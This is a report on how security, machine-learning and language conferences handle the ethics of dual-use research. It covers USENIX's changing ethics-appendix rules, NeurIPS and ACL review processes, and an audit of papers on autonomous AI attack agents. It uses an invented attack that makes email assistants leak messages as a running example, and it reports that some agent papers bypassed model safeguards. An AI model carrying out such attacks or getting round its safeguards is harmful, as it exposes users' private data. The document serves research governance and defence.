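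Also in 2022, IEEE S&P and USENIX set up the first research ethics committees, which examine papers after a reviewer raises an ethical concern. By then the old method no longer worked. USENIX's 288 committee members reviewed 1,414 submissions that year, and the full committee discussed only about a tenth of the papers that reached the second round (USENIX, 2022).

For its 2025 conference, USENIX required every paper to discuss ethics, even if the authors saw no ethical issue in their work. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024) gave authors an extra page for ethics and open science, and let them put the ethics discussion in the main text instead. Authors had to attest that they had read the ethics guidance and that their plans for after publication were ethical. USENIX last revised this version of the call on 22 August 2024, 13 days before the first deadline.

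### How many papers broke the new rule

According to Hantke and colleagues, the requirement surprised many authors, and USENIX rejected over 20% of submissions in the first of the year's two cycles, mainly because they lacked ethics sections. They cite the message the conference's chairs published afterwards.

Doupé (2025), in *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security*, quotes figures from that message. Over the year, the chairs rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions (14.7%) without review for breaking the submission policies, 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second.

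The 20% figure is plausible. It requires the first cycle to have had fewer than 1,225 submissions, and an even split between the cycles would give a rate of about 20.5%. The reason is less certain, because the quoted passage does not mention ethics sections, and authors could also break the submission policies by exceeding the page limit or revealing their names.

For the second cycle, USENIX told authors to put a section titled "Ethics considerations" immediately before the references, where the chairs could easily find it. This change suggests that ethics sections were at least part of the problem. Rejections without review then fell by more than half. The clearer instruction may have helped, but authors also had months to hear about the first cycle. For comparison, NDSS (2025), which had no such requirement, reported 58 rejections without review alongside 1,311 valid submissions, or about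 4%.

The number of rejections measures how many authors failed to follow instructions, not how many had done unethical research. A paper with no ethics section broke the rule even if the research was harmless, and a dangerous paper might have complied with only a poor ethics section.

### The analysis USENIX asked for in 2026

In 2025, USENIX offered its ethics guidelines as a starting point that authors did not have to follow precisely. In 2026, it expected a "stakeholder-based ethics analysis" in a one-page appendix called "Ethical Considerations", though authors could use another method if they justified it. The chairs could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing, inadequate or wrongly named.

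The analysis has four parts, which the invented attack on email assistants can illustrate.

**Stakeholders.** Authors list everyone the research may affect, including companies, society at large and the research team itself. For the email attack, the obvious stakeholders are the assistants' users and makers. People who wrote to those users are easier to overlook. They never chose to use an AI assistant, but the attacker would steal their messages too. Davis and colleagues concentrate on this first part in their guide to stakeholder analysis, written for authors who face this requirement. They connect the list of stakeholders to the research method, since a survey affects different people from a test of a live website.

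Authors describe how doing the research and publishing it would affect each stakeholder, "now and in the future". USENIX distinguishes tangible harms, such as losing money, from violations of rights. For example, a thief who reads someone's mail violates their privacy even without using what it contains. For attack agents, the future effects include what the agents could do with better models.

**Mitigations.** Authors say what they did to reduce each harm and which harms remain.

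Authors explain why they went ahead with the research and, separately, why they decided to publish it. They can weigh harms against benefits, ask whether anyone's rights would be violated, or do both. If the two approaches give different answers, authors explain which one they followed and why. They should also state and defend their assumptions about how likely each outcome is.

The separate explanations stop authors from using experiment safeguards, such as simulated inboxes, to justify publication.

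USENIX also tells researchers and reviewers to acknowledge that the most ethical path is sometimes "not to publish the research after it is complete". The same sentence was in the 2025 guidelines. This advice gives reviewers grounds to reject a sound paper whose authors followed every procedure, but USENIX does not give an example of such a paper or say how much danger would justify rejecting one. Researchers who take the advice never submit their work, so nobody can count how often it has an effect.

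USENIX does not consider approval from a university ethics board sufficient, because such boards may not understand security research. Copying an earlier paper's procedure is not sufficient either, since the same action may now bring fewer benefits or more harm. The second rule applies to authors who justify releasing an attack agent by pointing out that others have released one.

The guidance on dual-use research has little detail. USENIX notes that a faster way to find software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and asks researchers to "think broadly" about such effects, from the choice of project to publication. It is more specific about how to handle a newly discovered flaw, telling researchers when to report it, whom to tell and what to write in the paper. Researchers who have built a general-purpose attack agent get much less help, although their decision about what to release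 is probably harder.

### The reversal for 2027

USENIX made the ethics appendix optional for its 2027 conference, but its call for papers, revised on 7 July 2026, strongly encourages authors to write one. USENIX expects most papers to use established approaches and need only limited ethical analysis. It wants authors and reviewers to save substantive effort for research with new or substantive risks.

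| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics discussion | Compulsory | Compulsory | Recommended |
| Where it goes | Main text or extra page; in the second cycle, a section before the references | One-page appendix with a fixed name | Any clearly labelled section in the appendix |
| Method | Guidelines are a starting point | Four-part analysis, or a justified alternative | Authors choose, and can consult the 2026 guidelines |
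| If it is missing | Paper may be rejected | Chairs may reject the paper without review | Reviewers may ask for more information |

Reviewers still evaluate the ethics of every submission, and USENIX can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. The change mainly protects authors from having a paper rejected because they forgot a heading.

The USENIX call gives no reason for the change, but interviews by Hantke and colleagues suggest why it might have been welcome. A former programme chair said of the compulsory section that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mainly because of the rejections without review. Six of the 20 interviewees thought that some work, such as cryptography or analysing code on a researcher's own computer, did not need an in-depth discussion.

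The new approach depends on authors and reviewers recognising which papers are risky. An attack agent built much like its predecessors might pass for an established approach, even if a newer model makes it far more effective. It would be wise to include the full 2026 analysis in papers on such agents anyway.

Under the 2027 rules, the open-science appendix is still compulsory, so authors who withhold code must explain why, but those who release everything do not have to explain why that is safe. A team could therefore publish a working attack agent and meet every compulsory appendix requirement without mentioning misuse, unless a reviewer asked about it.

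### How six conferences compare

The table compares the rules for 2026 and adds two related conferences, the European Symposium on Security and Privacy (EuroS&P) and the Asia Conference on Computer and Communications Security (AsiaCCS). The USENIX entries come from its own call for papers. For the other three large conferences, the last two columns come from Hantke and colleagues, who described the rules in early 2026 but collected calls only up to the 2025 conferences.

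| Conference | Can reject a paper for inadequate ethics | Who examines a flagged paper | Ethics section in every paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Yes | Research ethics committee | Compulsory |
| IEEE S&P | Yes | Research ethics committee | Not compulsory |
| NDSS | Yes | Research ethics committee | Not compulsory |
| CCS | Yes | Track chairs, who each oversee a research area | Not compulsory |
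| EuroS&P | Yes | Outside the Hantke study | Outside the Hantke study |
| AsiaCCS | Yes | Outside the Hantke study | Outside the Hantke study |

By 2025, USENIX, IEEE S&P and NDSS all referred authors to *The Menlo Report*, and in 2026 four of the six conferences did. For 2026, CCS told authors that they did not strictly need an ethics board's approval, but asked them to reason about ethics beyond what a board would require. Its organisers also published a draft of the call for papers and invited comments.

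Accounts differ on whether only USENIX made the section compulsory. Hantke and colleagues say in their history that only USENIX did, but in their abstract they attribute compulsory sections to "some of the leading conferences". Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules* describes a requirement at USENIX and says only that IEEE S&P and CCS "emphasized" ethical review.

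Part of the confusion may come from conferences that require an ethics discussion only in some papers. In 2013, for example, USENIX required one in papers that studied human subjects, but not in every submission. The best-supported claim is that, up to early 2026, USENIX was the only one of the four largest conferences to require an ethics section in every paper. This claim does not cover EuroS&P or AsiaCCS.

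Authors should check the call for their submission cycle. In *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026*, the organisers warn that they have updated the call since the first cycle, and USENIX changed its ethics instructions between cycles in 2025.

### How a committee handles a flagged paper

Suppose the researchers submit their email attack to USENIX. A reviewer notices that one of the assistants is still vulnerable, flags the paper on the review form and explains why. One or two members of the research ethics committee then read the paper and send the researchers questions through the submission website. They might ask when the researchers contacted the company, whether any test involved a real inbox, and whether a reader could reconstruct the missing emails from the examples in the appendix.

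At USENIX in 2022, two committee members examined each flagged paper along with its reviews and the reviewers' discussion. If they found an ethical problem, all committee members without a conflict of interest suggested how to deal with it. The authors could reply to correct factual errors. For the email attack, the committee might advise the authors to remove a revealing example and to ask USENIX to hold the paper until the conference opens.

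The programme chairs make the final decision because the committee has no formal power to reject a paper. The chairs can accept the paper, reject it or, in rare cases, publish it with a statement about the ethical dispute.

Interviewees in the Hantke study mostly saw rejection as a last resort, after authors have had a chance to respond. Some problems can be fixed during review. For example, authors can warn a vendor they had not yet told, but nobody can undo the mistreatment of people in an experiment. Misuse of a published attack usually happens after review, so the committee can prevent some of it by changing what the authors release. It loses most of that power if they have already posted the paper and code online.

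The process also starts only if a reviewer notices a problem, and reviewers who concentrate on the technical work may miss it. One chair told Hantke and colleagues that the papers with the most ethical problems "are the ones that don't realize that ethics is applicable". This was a main reason for making everyone write an ethics section.

A committee could not realistically read every submission instead of only those that reviewers flag. The 2022 USENIX committee had 15 members, and there were 1,414 submissions. If reviewers had flagged one in ten, and two members had read each flagged paper, every member would have had about 19 papers to read. If two members had read every submission, each would have had about 189, on top of their ordinary reviewing.

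One interviewee suggested checking a random sample of the papers that nobody flagged. This would help the chairs estimate how many problems reviewers overlook, which they currently have no good way to know. It would do little to stop problem papers directly, because a 5% sample would miss 19 out of 20 of them on average.

### Encore and "hypocrite commits"

One of two disputes that shaped how conferences handle ethics was over Encore (2015), a system by Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster for measuring web censorship. Code on ordinary websites made visitors' browsers request pages that their governments might block. The visitors had not agreed to take part, and in a repressive country someone could have come under suspicion for a page they never chose to open. The networking conference that accepted the paper published it with a statement about these concerns on the first page.

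The second dispute was over the "hypocrite commits" study (2021), in which University of Minnesota researchers sent volunteer maintainers of the Linux kernel the deliberately flawed code that Kohno and colleagues describe. IEEE S&P had accepted the paper, but the researchers withdrew it after an outcry. Nine of the 20 people Hantke and colleagues interviewed named this case when explaining why conferences now take ethics more seriously. One senior researcher considered it only a catalyst and thought society as a whole had become more sensitive to ethical questions after the COVID pandemic and the Black Lives Matter movement.

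A stakeholder list might have helped in both cases by prompting the researchers to consider the website visitors and the maintainers, but they would still have had to decide whether to proceed. Encore's results could help people who live under censorship, so someone who weighs benefits against harms might accept a small risk to visitors that someone who reasons from rights would reject.

These cases are a limited guide to dual-use research because the main complaint in each was about the experiment. By the time a committee saw the paper, the browsers had already made their requests and the maintainers had already spent their time. An attack agent may be tested harmlessly and may become dangerous only with publication. USENIX chose its first ethics committee for experience in areas such as disclosure, research on human subjects, reverse engineering and measurement. Those skills help with flawed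 experiments, but estimating what criminals would gain from a new tool also requires knowing how criminals work.

Researchers disagree about publishing a controversial paper with a warning, as happened with Encore. Supporters told Hantke and colleagues that the warning shows how the committee reached its decision and discourages others from doing similar research. Critics said it sets a bad precedent because it suggests that authors can break the rules if their results are interesting enough. Preprints usually circulate without the warning. A warning would do even less for a paper whose danger lies in misuse, because attackers can ignore it and use the method.

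Rejection is similarly weak, because authors can take a rejected paper elsewhere. One interviewee had seen a paper that one of the four conferences rejected on ethical grounds appear at another. Two others were not worried, because papers at lesser venues have "basically no impact" and do little for a researcher's career. That may deter academics from unethical experiments, but it does not protect the public, because a working attack tool is just as useful to a criminal wherever it is published.

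### What researchers think of the rules

Hantke and colleagues analysed 99 calls for papers, the oldest from 1998, and 37 review forms from 2019 onwards. They also interviewed ten senior researchers, most of whom had chaired a programme or ethics committee, and ten junior ones, mostly doctoral students. The interviews ran from April 2025 to January 2026, while the compulsory section, which USENIX later dropped, was in force.

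The researchers also searched papers from 2000 to 2024 for terms such as "ethical considerations" and "review board". These terms were largely absent until the late 2000s, but by 2024 they appeared in 22.3% of papers at the four conferences, ranging from 16.5% at CCS to 28.3% at USENIX. The increase shows only that more authors mention ethics, and some of it may come from growth in fields that study people, where such statements have long been normal.

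Most interviewees wanted the rules to prevent harm and make researchers more aware of ethics. More than half said that writing an ethics section had helped them reflect on their work. But two junior researchers admitted to copying wording from other papers or having a language model write the section. A senior researcher compared the problem to strict password rules, which led people to reuse the same password everywhere.

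Half the interviewees complained that conferences change their guidelines every year. Authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference, so each change may force them to rewrite the section, and a formatting mistake can mean the paper isn't reviewed. One senior researcher said that every programme chair wants to run experiments, but that conferences run too many without evaluating them. USENIX used three sets of rules in three years, which fits this criticism.

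The other common complaint was poor training. Only seven of the 20 researchers interviewed had received any ethics training, five of them senior and two junior. The sample is too small to give a rate for the whole field, and people who care about ethics may have been more likely to agree to an interview. If so, training could be even rarer among other researchers.

Hantke and colleagues then asked for opinions on seven proposals, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

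| Proposal | Average score | A main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Add outside ethics experts to the committees | 4.60 | They may not understand security research |
| Write teaching material for each research method | 4.60 | Authors may only skim it |
| Pair new committee members with experienced ones | 4.25 | Good mentoring takes time |
| Train reviewers in ethics | 4.10 | Reviewers are already overworked |
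| Create one ethics committee for all four conferences | 4.00 | The conferences have different managers and tight schedules |
| Summarise the ethics discussion of each paper | 3.90 | The discussion may include sensitive details |
| Award a badge for thorough ethical reasoning | 2.45 | Ethics is too subjective to grade |

The scores are probably too favourable, because the interviewers told people to ignore whether a proposal was feasible. USENIX tried one of the two most popular ideas in 2025, when it added philosophers to its ethics committee and paired each with a technical member. Two interviewees said this worked well.

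Hantke and colleagues concluded that conferences should keep the section compulsory but define clear exceptions. Authors would answer USENIX's four questions about stakeholders, impacts, mitigations and the decision to proceed, and could then certify that their paper needed no further discussion. This would save almost as much work on low-risk papers as the 2027 rule does, but because everyone would have to answer the questions, it would be better at catching authors who have not realised that their work could be misused. Hantke and colleagues also call for shared standards across conferences and a joint body to maintain them.

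One of the study's authors, Ben Stock, has a stake in the subject. He co-chaired USENIX Security 2026, according to MyHuiban's *Información de la conferencia*, and so helped run one of the policies the study assesses. Still, the paper reports harsh criticism of the compulsory section, and its lead author, a doctoral researcher, conducted the interviews without the project's principal investigator.

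Several junior researchers wanted to consult an ethics committee before starting a study, when its advice could still change the design. For dual-use work, that would also be the time to plan what to release. At least four senior researchers thought committees lacked the capacity to give such early advice. Two recalled a service for such questions that had closed because few people used it. The authors who most needed advice may not have realised that they had anything to ask.

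## What machine learning and language conferences require and how they review it

NeurIPS received 21,575 main-track submissions in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). USENIX Security received about a ninth as many that year. NeurIPS needs ethics rules that suit everything from mathematical proofs to programs that generate faces, and it asks about misuse in much more general terms than the security conferences do.

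### From a statement to a checklist

The NeurIPS 2020 call for papers required authors to include a statement of their work's potential broader impact, both good and bad. It also warned that the conference might reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality, as *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* recorded at the time. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, said in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* that any flagged paper would need approval from a second set of reviewers with expertise in ethics.

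The programme chairs asked a pool of 22 ethics reviewers to look only at flagged papers with strong technical reviews, of which there were 13. The chairs rejected four and accepted seven on conditions, such as removing a dataset or discussing risks and mitigations more clearly. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a blog post that quotes these figures, objected that outsiders could not see the criteria behind the four rejections, and that a conference might end up rejecting papers because it disliked their questions or results.

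The separate statement lasted one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, explained that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. The new checklist combined questions about societal impact, limitations and research ethics with questions about reproducibility, which NeurIPS had covered in a separate checklist since 2019. NeurIPS put the new checklist in the paper template so that authors would see it while writing.

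The statement did not count towards the page limit in 2020, but from 2021 any discussion of harm had to fit within the limit, which Beygelzimer and colleagues raised from eight pages to nine. The discussion therefore took up space that could have gone to the paper's results. The checklist covered only negative impacts, so authors had less reason to write about hoped-for benefits. They could answer "no" or "n/a" to a question, and "no" was not in itself a reason to reject the paper.

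### What NeurIPS asks for now

In its 2026 conference handbook, NeurIPS (2026) requires the checklist but not a section on broader impacts. Authors should still consider possible harms, and can discuss them anywhere in the paper. On the review form, NeurIPS asks reviewers whether authors have done so adequately, and tells them to reward authors for being open about harms. The two highest overall scores are for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations, and an unaddressed one can justify the lowest score.

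The NeurIPS Code of Ethics tells researchers to consider whether anyone could use or misuse their technology to injure or kill people. If an application could open security vulnerabilities, they should recommend or build protections. If they release a model with a high risk of misuse, they should include safeguards that allow "controlled use", such as making users accept a code of conduct before they get access, though this will not stop a criminal who is willing to lie.

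Authors who expose a vulnerability should follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner. Some developers require a non-disclosure agreement, which could keep authors from submitting the paper.

Some other clauses are hard to apply to attack research. NeurIPS prohibits circulating work that "facilitates illegal activity", which, read literally, would exclude most new attack tools. In the Code, NeurIPS also asks authors to provide enough information for others to reproduce their results, but does not specify which duty comes first when that information would help an attacker. The 2026 NeurIPS handbook leaves some room by allowing a description of a paper's code to be part of that information.

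### The safeguards question

One checklist question is whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models that have a high risk of misuse, such as language models, image generators and datasets collected from the web. The table gives three invented answers for the attack on email assistants, which also involved training a small model to write the malicious emails.

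| Answer | Justification | What a reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | "Only vetted researchers can download the model, and we withhold the 40 emails that worked" | Which artifacts the authors restricted, and how |
| No | "We release the model openly because existing models write equally effective emails" | A claim about marginal risk, which the reviewer can ask the authors to support |
| n/a | "We release only the code that sends the emails and records the results" | That the question does not cover the release |

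Researchers releasing attack code could honestly answer "n/a", because the question covers only models and data. Users of Cochise, for example, supply the language model themselves, so Happe and Cito could reasonably have answered "n/a" if they had submitted it to NeurIPS without a new dataset.

Other parts of the process could still catch such a paper. The Code's clauses on safety and security apply to all technology, and reviewers can criticise authors for ignoring misuse. But the authors or a reviewer would have to recognise the danger on their own, because the only question about release safeguards would not prompt the authors to consider it. Adding the word "code" to that question would fix most of this problem.

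### From a flag to a decision

At NeurIPS 2026, a reviewer or an area chair (who oversees the reviews of a group of papers) could flag a paper for a possible violation of the Code of Ethics. Volunteer ethics reviewers then examined it. The conference asked each volunteer to take up to five papers, mostly between 6 and 20 July, with an emergency period until 13 August (NeurIPS, 2026).

Ethics reviewers describe the risks and recommend mitigations. For the email attack, they might ask the authors to restrict access to the model or test a defence. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that ethics reviewers that year recommended extra experiments, different datasets and limits on the distribution of code or data. More often, they asked authors to discuss an issue in the paper.

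Authors can see the ethics reviewers' comments and reply. The technical reviewers and the area chair consider the comments when they decide on the paper. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper themselves, so they have less power than Littman described in 2020, but the programme chairs can reject one on ethical grounds in extreme cases. NeurIPS says that the process is not disciplinary or punitive, and that in past rejections the authors received substantial guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

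Ethics reviewers may also miss a danger that nobody flagged. The NeurIPS (2024) guidance limited their task to ethical risks, "specifically those flagged by the primary reviewers". If a reviewer had flagged the email paper only because its test inboxes might contain real messages, the ethics reviewers could have settled that question without considering what criminals might do with the code.

As at the security conferences, the review can come too late, because NeurIPS allows authors to post preprints under their own names.

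### How often papers are flagged or rejected

| Year | Submissions | Flagged papers | Share | Ethics reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (main track) | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | 105 |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 or 500 | 4.4% or 4.6% | 128 |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% | 396 |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% | 377 |

The 2021 figures come from Bengio and colleagues, and the 2024 figures from a NeurIPS fact sheet (2024). The two totals for 2022 come from different reports by the ethics chairs. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) counted 419 papers in the main track and 81 in the datasets and benchmarks track, whereas NeurIPS (2023) gave 362 and 112 a year later. NeurIPS (2025) reported 641 ethics reviewers for 2025, but the programme chairs' published reflections on that year do not include the number of flagged papers.

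Very few flags lead to rejection. In 2021, Bengio and colleagues reported that the chairs accepted eight papers subject to ethical conditions, all of which were met. They also reported that the chairs rejected one main-track paper because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time, and a dataset paper partly for ethical reasons. In 2022, Luccioni and colleagues found the ethical problems in four dataset papers serious enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance, and left the final decision to the track's chairs.

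These numbers are weak evidence about dual-use research because most flags concern something else. According to NeurIPS, of the 395 main-track papers flagged in 2023, reviewers marked 122 for discrimination or bias and 76 for inappropriate applications or impact, the category closest to misuse. Reviewers could mark a paper for more than one concern. But Bengio and colleagues listed failure to disclose a vulnerability among the common problems of 2021, giving the example of researchers who attacked a publicly deployed system without adequately warning the people responsible for it.

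Flags also depend heavily on who reads the paper. In a 2021 experiment, NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. That is more than the 0.6 or so expected by chance, but each committee still did not flag most of the papers that the other did.

Ethics reviewers also disagreed with each other on 26% of the papers that received two ethics reviews. Both reviewers found an ethical issue in 39% of these papers and no issue in about 35%. In 2022, 103 of the 419 flagged main-track papers had no apparent ethical issue. Luccioni and colleagues blamed part of the confusion on a form that did not let reviewers explain why they had flagged a paper.

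In both years, the chairs searched for terms such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition" to find overlooked papers. Bengio and colleagues recommended making such searches systematic. A similar search for "jailbreak", "exploit" or "penetration testing" would take little effort and would help find attack papers whose authors and reviewers had not considered misuse. Somebody would still have to read the results, and ethics reviewers have little time. If each flagged paper in 2024 had received two ethics reviews, as NeurIPS intended in 2021, each ethics reviewer would have had about five papers.

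### The ACL's rule on disclosure

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language technology, has a more precise rule about attacks. Its publication ethics policy applies to its conferences, workshops and journals, and covers papers, code, datasets and presentations. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024), the original version published in June 2024, had no clause on coordinated disclosure. The ACL has since amended the policy several times, and began applying such a clause on 25 April 2025.

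The coordinated disclosure clause applies to work that describes a new way of making a model or other technology behave in an unintended and potentially harmful way. Authors must try to contact the developers and then wait at least 30 days before publishing the weakness anywhere, including on a preprint server. The wait can overlap with peer review. Authors must record whom they contacted, how and when, and the dates of any replies. A paper without this record may breach the policy.

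If the researchers behind the email attack wrote to all the affected companies on 1 March, they could submit the paper to an ACL conference the same day but could not post a preprint until 31 March. USENIX expects authors to disclose a flaw promptly but sets no minimum wait before a preprint. The ACL's clause is one of the few conference rules that can delay the first public version of an attack, not just the official publication.

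Thirty days is short compared with the 90-day maximum embargo that some open-source projects use, and developers may need longer to retrain a model. The rule does not require a developer to fix the problem or even reply, so a developer cannot block a paper by ignoring the report, but authors can comply while every user is still exposed. The policy calls for "a reasonable but limited amount of time", so authors could reasonably wait longer if a developer is making progress.

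Cahill and colleagues also limit the clause to cases where a specific, previously unpublished adversarial technique produces the harm. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in answer to an ordinary question, there is no vulnerability to disclose. The clause would cover the invented email attack if its technique were new. It probably would not cover Incalmo, since Incalmo exploits publicly known weaknesses and makes attacks easier mainly by automating them.

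**Societal impact.** Under the policy, discussing social effects is often appropriate but not required. Authors who include this discussion should make its relevance clear, connect their conclusions to a specific research problem, and acknowledge limitations and opposing views. Reviewers can assess it like any other part of the paper. The clause could stop an author from exaggerating how much the work helps defenders, but a paper that never mentions attackers would not violate it.

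**Harmful content.** Authors may include harmful material only if it is legal in the United States, relevant to the technical content and helpful to the explanation. Cahill and colleagues give hate speech, misinformation and accounts of trauma as examples of such material. Authors must also follow published guidance on presenting it and put a warning before it. The warning lets readers avoid material that might distress them, but it doesn't protect the victims of an attack, because a criminal looking for a working jailbreak will ignore it.

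The ACL can act after publication, usually by issuing a public correction and in rare cases by retracting the paper.

### How the ACL reviews risks

Most authors first encounter the ACL's rules through ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for several conferences. It uses a checklist to ask every author whether they discussed the potential risks of their work. The accompanying guidance mentions disinformation, surveillance and adversarial attacks, and tells authors to consider intentional misuse. Suggested mitigations include gated release, publishing a defence along with an attack, and monitoring for misuse.

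Authors can answer "no" to a question on the ACL checklist if they justify it, but the organisers reject without review any submission that systematically fails to give either justifications or references to the relevant sections. The organisers also ask authors to specify the intended use of the scientific artifacts they create, which include code. An attack agent therefore fits the ACL's questions better than the NeurIPS question about safeguards, although naming an intended use does not prevent other uses.

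A separate ethics section is optional. In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) told reviewers not to flag a paper for ethics review just because it lacked this section, and asked them to justify each flag. They added that potential dual use did not automatically mean a dataset on a sensitive topic, such as misinformation, needed a full ethics review. This advice leaves more time for serious cases, but an inexperienced reviewer might take it as a reason not to flag dual-use papers at all.

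Under ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, ethics reviewers look for substantial issues, defined as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of language research. They must relate each issue to the ACL's code of ethics and suggest how the authors could address it. One sample review concerns a system that could identify someone, correctly or not, as gay or transgender. The reviewer sees no way to avoid the harm and recommends that the authors promise not to release the model, data or code.

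Comparing a paper with current norms makes another release of jailbreak code look normal if many groups already publish such code. USENIX tried to avoid this weakness in its 2026 guidance.

At the 2024 ACL conference, reviewers flagged 391 papers, and the ethics chairs selected 75 for full review, according to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024). The committee reported decisions on 56. It found no issues in one, minor issues in 24 and major issues in 27, and recommended rejecting four. Rejections on ethical grounds were rare at ACL too, but the ethics chairs' first reading removed most of the unnecessary flags before they reached an ethics reviewer.

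### ICML, ICLR and ECML PKDD

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) adopted a compulsory impact statement after NeurIPS had dropped its own, and *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (Jessica, 2024) described it as a recent addition. Under ICML's 2024 template, authors whose work had only the familiar consequences of advancing machine learning could use a stock sentence to state that there are many potential consequences but none that needs to be highlighted. This saves theorists from inventing risks, but it also makes it easy for researchers who write attack papers to avoid the subject.

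The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) has authors agree to a code of ethics. For its 2026 conference, it encouraged but did not require an ethics statement, which did not count towards the page limit.

ECML PKDD, a European conference on machine learning and data mining, drafted a new code in February 2026 that drew on ICLR's. Its *Ethics* (2026) tells participants to minimise threats to health, safety, security and privacy, but has no specific question about misuse or release. Anyone with an ethical concern during review must bring it to the steering committee, and the conference can refuse to present a paper at any point.

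| Venue | Discussion of impact | What authors must do about misuse or release |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2026 | Compulsory checklist, no compulsory section | Answer a question on safeguards for risky models and data; follow the owner's disclosure procedure |
| ICML, 2024 | Compulsory statement; a stock sentence may be enough | Nothing specific, though misuse can count as a societal consequence |
| ICLR, 2026 | Optional statement | Agree to a general code of ethics |
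| ACL, as amended in 2025 | Compulsory checklist, optional ethics section | Answer a question on risks; give developers at least 30 days' notice of a new attack technique |
| ECML PKDD, 2026 | None specified in the code | Follow a general duty to minimise harm |

Authors can reuse most of a careful account of misuse when they submit to another of these conferences, though anyone who wants to avoid the subject can choose a venue that requires less discussion of it.

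### What the Partnership on AI recommended

In 2021 the Partnership on AI made six recommendations for responsible publication. It asked researchers to disclose more information in their papers and to make discussion of harmful consequences a normal part of research. It asked research leaders to review those consequences earlier in a project and to praise people who identified them. It asked conferences and journals to include harmful consequences in their review criteria and to set up a separate review process for risky papers.

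Conferences have largely adopted the last two recommendations. The NeurIPS review form includes a question about negative impacts, and NeurIPS, the ACL and several security conferences have separate ethics reviewers. But NeurIPS began its ethics review in 2020, before the Partnership made its recommendations, so the Partnership was partly endorsing an existing practice. Checklists have also made some disclosure routine, and NeurIPS asks reviewers to reward candour, which is close to the recommendation on praise.

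Earlier review has been harder to achieve because researchers submit a project to a conference only when it is finished. At the 2021 conference of the ACL's North American chapter (NAACL), reviewers sent 143 of 1,797 main-track papers (8%) to the ethics committee (NAACL, 2021). The chairs later argued in *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) that a programme committee was not the best group to check compliance with ethical standards, and that as much of the review as possible should happen before submission. Some institutions have moved in this direction. Luccioni and colleagues reported that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had started internal ethics reviews and had cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus.

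### Why this is not a misuse threat model

All of these rules can prompt authors to mention misuse, but none requires a misuse threat model. The authors of the email attack could satisfy the ACL's checklist by writing:

> Criminals could use this technique to steal private messages. We informed the four affected companies on 1 March and waited 30 days before publishing. We hope our results will help developers build safer assistants.

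A reviewer could check the dates, but would not know which criminals would benefit, what they could already do without the paper, or how much cheaper the new attack is. The paper also leaves out whether existing spam filters stop the attack and how many users remain exposed. Kapoor and colleagues' six steps would require answers to most of these questions.

A conference could require a threat model only for papers that introduce an attack or release something that could carry one out. It could ask those authors only what someone could do with their code, model or data that they could not do as easily before. Authors could answer by comparing their work with the best existing tool, a comparison technical reviewers already know how to assess. Most authors at a general machine-learning conference have no attack to analyse, so requiring a threat model from everyone would produce thousands of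 pages of speculation. Many reviewers would also struggle to judge an estimate of criminal behaviour.

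## Whether compulsory requirements change what authors do

A conference can make authors write about misuse, but it is harder to tell whether writing about misuse leads them to prevent it. Some studies count what papers report, including papers from the one year NeurIPS required an impact statement. Others follow individual projects to see whether an ethics review changed them.

### What papers on attack agents report

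Happe and Cito's audit covers 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 on autonomous offensive agents. The figures here come from their 2026 revision, which uses searches from June 2026, not from the June 2025 preprint.

Happe and Cito searched Scopus, an index of published research, and kept 35 of the 215 papers it returned. Because Scopus misses many preprints, they also checked 186 papers that cited either of two early and influential papers among those 35, and added 19. To qualify, a paper had to present an agent that carries out attacks and report a test of it. They left out benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, and programs that only solve hacking puzzles or write exploits.

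They scored each paper on eleven dimensions, drawn mostly from *The Menlo Report* and the 2026 rules of six security conferences. Most dimensions were scored by whether the paper covered the subject fully, partly or not at all. Happe did the scoring and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then scored the papers using the same codebook, and the researchers reviewed every disagreement.

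| Dimension | What the 54 papers reported |
|---|---|
| Ethics section | 37% had a separate section, and 31% had remarks elsewhere in the paper |
| Stakeholders and benefits | All named at least one group that would benefit; 56% named two or more |
| Impacts and trade-offs | 44% described good and bad effects; 7% explicitly weighed them and stated a decision |
| Dual use | 57% recognised it; 35% gave a concrete example or effect |
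| Future models | 17% said that better models would change how well the agent works |
| Experiment safeguards | 91% described at least one; 33% described more than one |
| Ethics board | Relevant to ten papers, of which one reported an ethical screening |
| New vulnerabilities | One paper found some, and its authors told the vendors |
| Bypassed model safeguards | 17% bypassed a model's safeguards, and none reported telling its developer |
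| Release | 39% released code, 11% printed attack prompts only, 7% withheld or restricted material for security, and 43% did not mention availability |
| Advice for defenders | 7% gave advice specific to AI attackers, and 24% gave generic advice |

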